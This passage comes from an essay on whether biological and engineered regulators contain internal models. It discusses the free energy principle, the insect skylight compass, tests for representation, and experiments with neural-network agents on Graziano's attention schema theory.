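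They suspect that the theory explains little about cognition, because almost any system can be described as reducing prediction errors. They still find it useful as a mathematical language that connects results from control theory, physics and biology.

### Does a description that fits every regulator explain any of them?

The same doubt applies to Virgo and colleagues' theorem, although its description in terms of beliefs does not fit every system. If the two-state thermostat is wired backwards, so that it heats a warm room and leaves a cold one alone, the temperature leaves the good range from every starting point. The thermostat then has no regulating set, so no observer can attribute beliefs to it that meet the theorem's conditions.

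However, the theorem distinguishes the two thermostats only by restating that one keeps the room in range and the other does not. Saying that the first works because it has suitable beliefs would be circular, since the observer derived those beliefs from the fact that it works. The wiring explains the difference better. The forum post *Why I'm not into the Free Energy Principle* similarly argues that a thermostat can be described as "predicting" a constant temperature and making the prediction come true, but is easier to understand as a feedback controller.

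Defenders of the free energy principle concede part of this. *The free energy principle made simpler but not too simple* (2022) calls the principle "(almost) tautological" and says that it is probably not useful by itself. The paper compares it to the principle of least action in physics, which does not explain how to throw a ball but can be used to calculate the path of a particular throw. In the same way, a researcher who commits to a particular generative model of an organism has a theory that experiments could refute. This is a good answer to the charge that the approach can never explain anything. But experiments that match the model's predictions would support that particular model, not the claim that every organism has one.

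Seth, Korbak and Tschantz (2022), in *A continuity of Markov blanket interpretations under the Free Energy Principle*, propose a practical test, by which it is reasonable to say a system has a model if saying so leads to testable predictions that nobody would have made otherwise. They think the governor is a model from an outside observer's point of view but does not have one, and they regard the difference between being and having a model as a matter of degree.

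The governor does badly on this test because the pendulum equation already predicts everything its arms do. The hypothesis that the brain estimates gravity does much better because it predicted the false acceleration signals that researchers found in monkeys.

A thermometer is a less clear case. *Some Interesting Observations on the Free Energy Principle* describes the height of a mercury column as encoding beliefs about the air temperature, and argues that a thermometer's designer would start from a generative model rather than equations of motion. The designer must know which height corresponds to which temperature, but people usually call this calibration.

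### Degrees of triviality

Another reply is that some models are more trivial than others. Virgo and colleagues place many simple robots and simulated creatures somewhere between a doorstop, whose model would be trivial, and a detective. *Bayesian mechanics for stationary processes* suggests that cognitive systems may differ from simpler ones in how much structure their generative models have.

The cruise control is one of the intermediate cases. In their paper on the internal model principle, Baltieri and colleagues prove that any controller with an internal model in the control theorist's sense can also be described as having beliefs. Once the car has settled on the 4-degree hill, an observer can read the running total as a belief that the slope is and will remain 4 degrees. The belief would be different on another hill, so it is less trivial than the doorstop's. But sensor readings no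 longer change the belief, because the error stays at zero.

One crude way to measure triviality is to count the possibilities that an agent's state rules out. The doorstop's single state rules out none of the positions in its regulating set, while each of the detective's accusations rules out two of the three suspects. In the thermostat's normal cycle, each of its states rules out one temperature in four. With the largest regulating set, each state rules out only one in seven, so the result depends on which regulating set the observer chooses.

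Detailed beliefs may also contribute nothing to regulation. With a better sensor, the thermostat could store the exact temperature and so have exact beliefs, but still switch the heater at the same moments as before. Virgo and colleagues would like a method for removing the trivial parts of an interpretation, but they do not offer one.

*Bootstrapping Life-Inspired Machine Intelligence* (2026) points out that saying an organism has a model can either describe its behaviour or make a claim about its internal organisation, and the second needs evidence. Its example is the worm *C. elegans*, whose model consists of largely preset transitions between ways of moving, with a few branch points that act as simple decisions. The model is modest, but a biologist could look for the branch points in the worm's nervous system.

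Saying that a thermostat has a model in the weaker sense implies very little else about it. *From Maps to Metabolism* (2026) accepts that a thermostat contains a model of the room's temperature, and points out that nobody concludes from this that it is conscious.

### Two descriptions of the same coupling

Virgo and colleagues suggest that models and dynamical coupling are "two sides of the same coin". This is almost literally true in their theorem, because an observer can work out the beliefs from the regulating set and the regulating set from the beliefs. *The anticipating brain is not a scientist* takes a similar view of Friston's simulations, in which "inference" results from ordinary physical and chemical interactions. It argues that this is evidence that an animal is directly coupled to its environment, not cut off from it.

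If this is right, van Gelder could correctly describe the governor and the engine as two coupled systems, and an observer could still attribute beliefs to the governor. A passive walker would not be a counterexample to the theorem, because its steady gait is a regulating set. But then the theorem doesn't support the idea that the cerebellum contains a forward model, since a passive walker satisfies the theorem without having a forward model.

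Attributing beliefs to a regulator also doesn't explain how it works. Suppose one thermostat uses a bimetallic strip and another uses a computer that simulates the room, and both switch the heater at the same temperatures. An observer who sees only whether the heater is on would attribute the same two beliefs to both, although only the second thermostat has a part that predicts the room's temperature.

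## Whether hardware can be a model, and what depends on the answer

To find out whether a regulator contains a model, and not just whether an observer can attribute one to it, one has to examine its parts. In animals, many of those parts are well-shaped pieces of hardware. The semicircular canals are a good test case, because one can argue step by step that they are a model:

1. Over the range of ordinary head movements, the displacement of the fluid in the canals matches the velocity of the head.
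2. Natural selection preserved this match because it helps animals control their eyes and bodies.
3. Animals use the match, since their reflexes respond to the fluid's displacement as if it were the head's velocity.
4. If something matches a target, and if selection preserved it and animals use it for that reason, then it is a model of the target.

It follows that the canals are a model of the head's rotation, although no part of them predicts anything. The same reasoning would apply to a cockroach's legs, whose springiness suits running. If this reasoning is sound, many bodies that seem to regulate without a model have one in their shape.

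### The pattern of the sky in an insect's eye

Insect eyes are a clearer example of hardware that matches the world. Desert ants and honeybees find their way partly by the polarisation of skylight. Direct sunlight vibrates equally in all directions at right angles to its path, but light scattered by the air vibrates mostly in one of them. Across the sky, the scattered light's main directions of vibration form circles around the sun. This pattern is symmetrical about the line that runs from the horizon through the sun and the point overhead, so an insect that can find the line can use it as a compass.

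*The Hymenopteran Skylight Compass* (Wehner, 1989) reports that bees and ants use a simpler method than using spherical geometry to calculate the sun's position from a small patch of sky, which an insect could do in principle. They rely on a strip at the top edge of the eye, which contains 2.5% of the eye's facets in the bee and 6.6% in the ant. Each facet in the strip has two sets of receptors at right angles that inhibit each other, so its output depends on the light's direction of vibration and not on its brightness. The facets' preferred directions fan out gradually across the strip, roughly as the directions of vibration do across the sky.

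As the insect turns on the spot, the strip's total response is greatest when its pattern lines up with the sky's. A single nerve cell that added up the outputs could signal that moment. The insect can then use the colour of the sky to tell which end of the line is toward the sun.

Wehner calls this arrangement a matched filter, and the title of one of his earlier papers describes such filters as "neural models of the external world". *Matched filtering and the ecology of vision in insects* quotes his view that the filters restrict what the brain can learn from its surroundings but "free the brain from the need to perform more intricate computations". *Polarization vision a uniform sensory capacity* gives the further example of the backswimmer, an aquatic insect. Part of its eye is most sensitive to horizontally polarised light, the kind that a flat water surface mostly reflects.

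Wehner and his colleagues worked out bees' and ants' map of the sky from the mistakes the insects made. They trained the insects to head in a particular direction under the whole sky, then tested them with light that vibrated in a single direction. In one example, this light occurs 110 degrees to the right of the sun in the natural sky, but the matching receptors sit 135 degrees to the right of straight ahead. The response is therefore greatest when the insect faces 25 degrees to the left of the sun. The insect takes this to be the sun's direction and heads 25 degrees off course.

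After more than 10,000 tests, the researchers had a map of where in the sky bees and ants expect to see each e-vector, the direction in which light vibrates. The insects' receptors have much the same layout. In Wehner's words, the array "is the insect's e-vector map". The map is a simplification because the receptors stay fixed while the real pattern changes as the sun climbs. Under a full sky, the errors from the left and right halves cancel.

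The ant's eye supports the idea of a hardware model better than the canals do, because its receptors keep the pattern of the sky even at night. The fluid in a canal matches the head's movement only while the head is pushing it, just as the length of the spring on Thobani's bicycle matched the ground only while the ground pressed on it.

The claim about natural selection needs some care in the ant's case because, as Wehner points out, much of the match between eye and sky is a by-product of the eye's shape. The receptors' preferred directions follow the meridians of a rounded eye, which converge at the top of the eye much as the sky's pattern centres on the sun. But selection seems to have improved the match. Facets in the ant's strip have three times as many ultraviolet receptors as facets elsewhere, and these receptors are unusually sensitive to polarisation. Squires provides comparable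 evidence for the canals, finding that their dimensions are close to the best possible. The argument requires only that selection preserves a match, even if the match began as a by-product.

### Keys, thermometers and printed maps

The weak point is the definition of a model in the last step. A key's notches match the pins of a lock, a locksmith cut them to match, and people use the key because it fits. If a locksmith's purpose can take the place of natural selection, the definition makes the key a model of the lock. Kennaway thought it absurd to call a keycard a model of its lock.

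One could answer that a model's states must change as its target changes. The fluid in the canals meets this stricter condition, because it moves further when the head turns faster. The layout of the ant's eye does not, because it stays fixed while the ant in effect turns it to match the sky.

A better answer is that a poor match in the ant's eye leads to a specific mistake. A worn key fails to open the door, but the ant goes 25 degrees to the left, which would be correct if the sky were arranged like its eye. This is why Wehner could reconstruct the map from the ant's errors. Requiring that a poor match lead to this kind of mistake would exclude the key from the definition and keep the ant's eye.

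Another objection is that a sensor's signal is not about the sensor's own physics. A mercury thermometer works only because mercury expands evenly, but the height of the column represents the temperature of the air, not the expansion of the mercury. Similarly, the signal from a canal is about the velocity of the head, not drag in a narrow tube. On this view, the fluid supplies a measurement but does not model anything.

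An experiment with bees shows that a signal can be false while the hardware producing it still matches the world. Rossel and Wehner showed bees an unpolarised light and varied its brightness as the bees turned, so that it was brightest when a chosen part of the strip faced it. The bees oriented exactly as they would have to light polarised in the corresponding direction. Their eyes signalled polarisation that was not there, which is a clear case of misrepresentation, but the layout of the receptors matched the sky as well as before.

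A defender of hardware models can reply that the fluid performs an operation that would otherwise require a computer. An engineer who mounted an accelerometer on a helmet would need a few lines of code to add up acceleration into velocity, and if that code counts as a model, the fluid should too. This seems right, but it gives little support to the claim that the canals contain a model. The code would contain nothing about heads or necks, only the rule that velocity is accumulated acceleration, which is true of anything that moves. Most engineers would call it signal processing. On Laurens and Angelaki's account, velocity storage in the brain has a better claim to contain a model, because its parameters have to suit the rate at which the cupula returns, but that model represents the canal and is located in the brain.

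An animal cannot revise its hardware, which also counts against calling the hardware a model but does not rule it out. The ant's map stays wrong in the same way however often the ant goes astray. A printed map cannot revise itself either, and it is still a map after the coastline has changed. A person who reads the map may notice the error and allow for it, and the brain can do something similar when vision corrects the false signal after a long spin. In both cases the revision takes place in the user. A model that cannot change does, however, limit what an animal can learn from having it.

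The argument succeeds for the ant's eye if a model can be a fixed pattern whose resemblance to its target explains both success and error. For the canals, it shows only that a sensor suits its job. Neither the eye nor the canals give the animal something it can consult when the target is absent.

### Four tests for a representation

Philosophers and roboticists have proposed stricter tests for what counts as a model than resemblance and use. Brooks drew his slogan that the world is its own best model from building robots in which simple layers of control linked sensing directly to action. Such a robot looked at the room again instead of storing a map of it. This suggests testing any supposed model by asking whether fresh sensing could replace it.

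The philosophers Andy Clark and Josefa Toribio replied in a 1994 paper, "Doing Without Representing?", that such examples prove little because the tasks are too easy. They described other tasks as "representation-hungry". Some involve things that are absent or do not exist, such as planning next year's holiday. Others depend on abstract properties, such as picking out the valuable objects in a room when those objects may have nothing physical in common.

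In his 2007 book *Representation Reconsidered*, William Ramsey asked what a state has to do to count as a representation. He accepted inner maps and simulations that a system uses in place of the real thing. He argued that merely responding to one thing and triggering another is not enough, since a gun's firing pin does that. He also rejected the idea that a system tacitly represents whatever its structure happens to suit.

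Rick Grush's test for a model, from a 2004 paper on what he called emulators, is whether the system can run offline. An emulator is a forward model that receives efference copies (copies of motor commands) and produces the sensory signals that should follow. Grush proposed that the brain runs emulators alongside the body during movement and offline when a person imagines moving.

The table applies these tests to the canals, to the brain's running estimate of gravity and to a predictor for standing.

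| Test | Canals | Gravity estimate | Predictor for standing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brooks: could fresh sensing replace it? | they are the fresh sensing | not in the dark | usually |
| Clark and Toribio: is the target absent or abstract? | no | present, but hidden by ambiguous signals | a fraction of a second ahead of the senses |
| Ramsey: does it stand in for its target? | no, it relays a signal | yes | yes, if people have one |
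| Grush: can it run offline? | no | nobody has shown that it can | partly, in Gawthrop and colleagues' design |

The gravity estimate does well on Ramsey's test because the brain rotates the estimate as the head turns, then uses it in place of a direct measurement of gravity. In the dark, reading the otoliths again could not replace the estimate, since the second reading would be as ambiguous as the first. The task is also a little like those Clark and Toribio describe, because the brain has to respond differently to tilts and accelerations that bend the hairs in the same way.

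Grush's test is harder for the gravity estimate to pass. An emulator needs efference copies, which do not seem to affect the cells that Mildren and Cullen recorded. The anterior vermis is a better place to look for an emulator.

For standing, the answers depend on the delay. Feedback on slightly old measurements is enough with the body's own delay, and Brooks could say that the world still serves as its own model. A predictor would help with the longer delays in Rasman and colleagues' experiment, although people may have managed without one.

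The ant's eye is a borderline case for Ramsey. Its layout works like a map of the sky, and its resemblance to the sky explains why the ant succeeds. But the ant always compares this map directly with the sky, so the map never substitutes for the sky.

### From a model of attention to reports of consciousness

What counts as a model matters for a larger claim about the mind. The neuroscientist Michael Graziano argues that the brain needs a model of its own attention to control it, and that this model explains why people say they are conscious. By attention he means that the brain strengthens some signals at the expense of others, as when someone listens to one voice in a crowd. He calls the model an attention schema, by analogy with the body schema, the brain's model of the body.

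Graziano (2016), in *Consciousness Engineered*, explains the idea with an imaginary robot that looks at an apple and answers questions. If the robot has a model of the apple, it can report that the apple is red and round. If it also has a model of itself, it can describe its own body and history. But if someone asks about the robot's mental relationship to the apple, it has nothing to report.

Graziano then gives the robot a simplified model of its attention. This model includes what attention does but not how attention works, so the robot reports that it has a mental possession of the apple and that this possession has no physical properties. In Graziano's view, people claim to have subjective experience for the same reason.

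In *Consciousness and the attention schema*, Graziano (2020) acknowledges a common complaint that his theory explains why a machine would say it is conscious but not why anyone is conscious. He answers that the brain's models are always caricatures, and that science does not have to find something with exactly the properties a caricature shows. Whether or not that answer is satisfactory, the theory requires the brain to have the model.

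### Does good control of attention require a model?

Graziano supports this partly with a principle from control engineering, which he states with varying strength. In 2016 he wrote that a control system "benefits from" an internal model, but that some control is possible without one. In *The attention schema theory* (2015), he and Webb had called an internal model "essential for efficient control" and concluded that the brain almost certainly has an attention schema. According to *Illusionism Big and Small* (2024), the brain "may need" one.

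Graziano (2022) makes both claims in *A conceptual framework for consciousness*. He first describes it as a fundamental principle of engineering that a controller benefits from a model, and later concludes that good control of attention "is possible only with a control model". Kennaway's objection to the milder claim started the exchange in which Byrnes imagined his thermostat with a camera. Byrnes defended the claim that models help, but thought Graziano was wrong to call them essential.

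The two claims support different conclusions. Suppose that brains with an attention schema are twice as likely to control attention well as brains without one. Learning that people control their attention well would then double the odds that they have a schema, for example from 1:1 to 2:1. Good control would prove that they have a schema only if it were impossible without one.

Graziano cites three works for the principle, and none of them establishes necessity:

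- The regulator in Conant and Ashby's theorem could be a fixed rule that contains no description of attention.
- Francis and Wonham's principle concerns exact regulation and a model of the disturbance. If a light flashed every two seconds and drew a person's attention away, the controller would need something that repeats every two seconds, which would be a model of the light and not of attention.
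- The third work is a textbook on model predictive control, a method in which a computer simulates the plant under various commands and chooses the best. It shows that engineers can build controllers around a model, but the cruise control in the first section has no such part.

Graziano's comparison with blood flow also counts against the claim that regulation needs a model. In the 2020 article he notes that people cannot sense the pattern of blood flow in their brains, and infers that the brain has no model of it, or at least none that people can access. Yet the body regulates this flow closely, through hardware suited to the task, much like a preflex. When blood pressure rises, the muscle in the walls of the brain's arteries contracts in response to the stretch, which helps to keep the flow steady.

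Wentworth's repaired theorem would be a better source. It explains why a regulator that may later face many different tasks would store a summary of its information. Graziano proposes that the brain uses the attention schema to control attention, predict what other people will do and support reports. But nobody has shown that the brain meets the theorem's conditions in this case.

### Which sense of model the theory needs

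A person can report an experience only if speech and thought have access to states that represent attention. Those states must be separate from attention and able to misrepresent it, so a controller that merely suits attention is not enough. Graziano relies on this separation to explain attention without awareness, which he thinks occurs when the schema fails to register where attention has gone. In the first section's terms, the brain must have a model, not just be one. The model doesn't have to run offline, because a person can report an experience while having it.

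The circuits that direct attention might have time constants that suit it, as the semicircular canals suit the movements of the head, and attention would then be easy to control. But those circuits would contain nothing for a person to report, so a hardware model of this kind would not explain what people say about their experience. Someone who counts such a match as a model can more easily defend the principle that every good controller has a model, but can no longer use that principle to explain those reports.

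The brain's estimate of head velocity might illustrate how one model can support both control and report. In Bertolini and colleagues' patients, one stored signal seemed to support both eye movements and the feeling of turning. Comparable evidence for attention would be an error with the same size and timing in both the control of attention and reports of awareness.

Graziano's human evidence is less specific. He cites experiments in which a faint stimulus draws people's attention although they report no awareness of it. They then have trouble keeping their attention on the stimulus, suppressing it, or learning to shift attention away from it in a particular direction. He predicts this if awareness depends on a model that helps control attention. However, a stimulus too weak to reach awareness may also be too weak to reach the circuits that direct attention. Even a controller with no model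 fails if its measurements don't arrive, as the cruise control would with a broken speed sensor.

### Catching a ball with a spotlight of attention

Artificial agents allow a more direct test, because researchers can add or remove the schema. Wilterson and Graziano (2021), in *The attention schema theory in a neural network agent*, trained a small neural network to catch a falling ball, shown as a single black pixel on a 10-by-10 grid. At each step, every other pixel had a 50% chance of turning black, except inside a movable 3-by-3 square, the agent's spotlight of attention. The agent gained half a point for each step on which the spotlight covered the ball and 2 points for catching the ball with a paddle, and lost the same amounts for failing.

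The schema was a second grid that showed where the spotlight was. The agent learned the task with this grid, but performed much worse when the grid was switched off after training. An agent that never had the grid learned poorly. In a 2022 article, Graziano takes such results to confirm that a good control system needs "a descriptive and predictive model" of what it controls.

But Wilterson and Graziano make clear that the second grid copied the spotlight's position exactly and predicted nothing. Without this grid, the agent had to find the spotlight in the noise. When the spotlight covers the ball, it looks like a 3-by-3 block with one black pixel, and in a typical frame two or three other blocks look the same by chance. In control terms, the grid was a sensor on the plant. The experiment therefore shows that a controller benefits from a clear measurement of what it controls, which Kennaway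 would not have disputed.

Piefke, Doerig and colleagues (2024), in *Computational characterization of the role of an attention schema*, made the test more informative by no longer giving the agent a copy. The second grid contained a square that started at the same place as the spotlight, but the agent moved the two separately and could use the square however it liked. The average scores were:

| Second grid | Tracking the ball (best possible 4) | Catching it (best possible 2) |
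|---|---|---|
| square that the agent controls | 3.74 | 1.73 |
| exact copy of the spotlight's position | 3.73 | 1.77 |
| square moving at random after training | 0.93 | −0.03 |
| square removed after training | −0.82 | −0.89 |
| no square during training | −0.39 | −0.84 |

The agent had learned to use the square to keep track of its spotlight, although the square did not copy the spotlight's movements exactly. A separate network could locate the spotlight 60% of the time from the noisy view alone and 81% of the time from the view and the square together. Even so, the agent did as well as one with a perfect copy.

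This is better evidence for a model than the original experiment, because the agent had to keep the square up to date and the square could be wrong. The square worked somewhat like a state estimator that the agent updated through its own commands. But Piefke and colleagues had also removed the store of past frames that the earlier agent used as memory. The square was then the agent's main way to carry information from one step to the next, so part of its benefit may have come simply from giving the agent a memory.

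Piefke and colleagues also trained agents with other levels of noise. Making the square move randomly hurt performance most when half the pixels were noisy. It hurt much less when there was little noise, or when every pixel outside the spotlight was black, which made the spotlight obvious. The schema was therefore useful to the extent that the agent could not work out the state of its attention from what it saw. They trained only one agent at each level, so the exact pattern is uncertain, but the result suggests that the schema helps under some conditions rather than being necessary.

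### Schemas in larger networks

Later experiments used the kind of attention found in transformers, the networks behind most chatbots, in which learned scores determine how strongly each part of the input affects the others. *Attention Schema in Neural Agents* (2023) compared five ways of connecting attention to a part that controls it, and the one based on Graziano's theory performed best. Saxena, Jurado Ruiz and colleagues (2025), in *Attention Schema-based Attention Control (ASAC)*, added a module that compresses a transformer's attention scores into a limited set of learned codes and then reconstructs the scores. They report more accurate image classification, faster learning and greater resistance to noise. These gains may come from the compression, since forcing any signal through a small set of codes can remove noise, whether or not the codes model attention.

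Farrell, Ziman and Graziano (2024), in *Testing Components of the Attention Schema Theory in Artificial Neural Networks*, found that a schema that learned to predict a network's own attention did not significantly improve image classification. They did find a social benefit. One network classified pictures while the researchers recorded its attention, and a second network judged whether each record was genuine or scrambled, a task on which guessing would be right half the time.

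| Network that produced the record | Judge with a schema | Judge without a schema |
|---|---|---|
| with a schema | 81% | 71% |
| without a schema | 55% | 53% |

A schema made networks somewhat better at judging attention, but mainly it made their own attention easier for others to judge. In another task, pairs of networks coloured a picture together and lost points when they chose the same pixels. Pairs in which both networks had a schema earned an average reward of 2.04, compared with 1.91 when only one had a schema and 1.76 when neither did. In the mixed pairs, the network without a schema learned to colour more and more pixels, apparently because its partner had become predictable.

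The networks with schemas also had a stage that switched off some attention scores, and the judges saw the scores after this stage. That could have made genuine records easier to tell from scrambled ones even if the networks had never learned to predict their own attention. Farrell and colleagues ruled out a general benefit from added complexity by showing that the schema did not help networks learn a second image task. Comparing the networks with schemas to networks that had the switching stage but no training in self-prediction would show how much of the social benefit came from the model.

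None of these experiments tested whether an agent would describe its attention as an experience. *Towards full-stack functionalist theories of consciousness* (2026) points out that explaining why a model of attention would help control attention does not yet explain why the information in it should produce everything people associate with awareness. The estimate of gravity, for example, is also a simplified model that affects what people feel and report, and it contains nothing about crystals or hair cells. Yet people who rely on it say that they are tilted, not that they have something non-physical. Graziano therefore has to explain reports of awareness by what a model of attention in particular contains, and the principle that controllers benefit from models does not help explain them.
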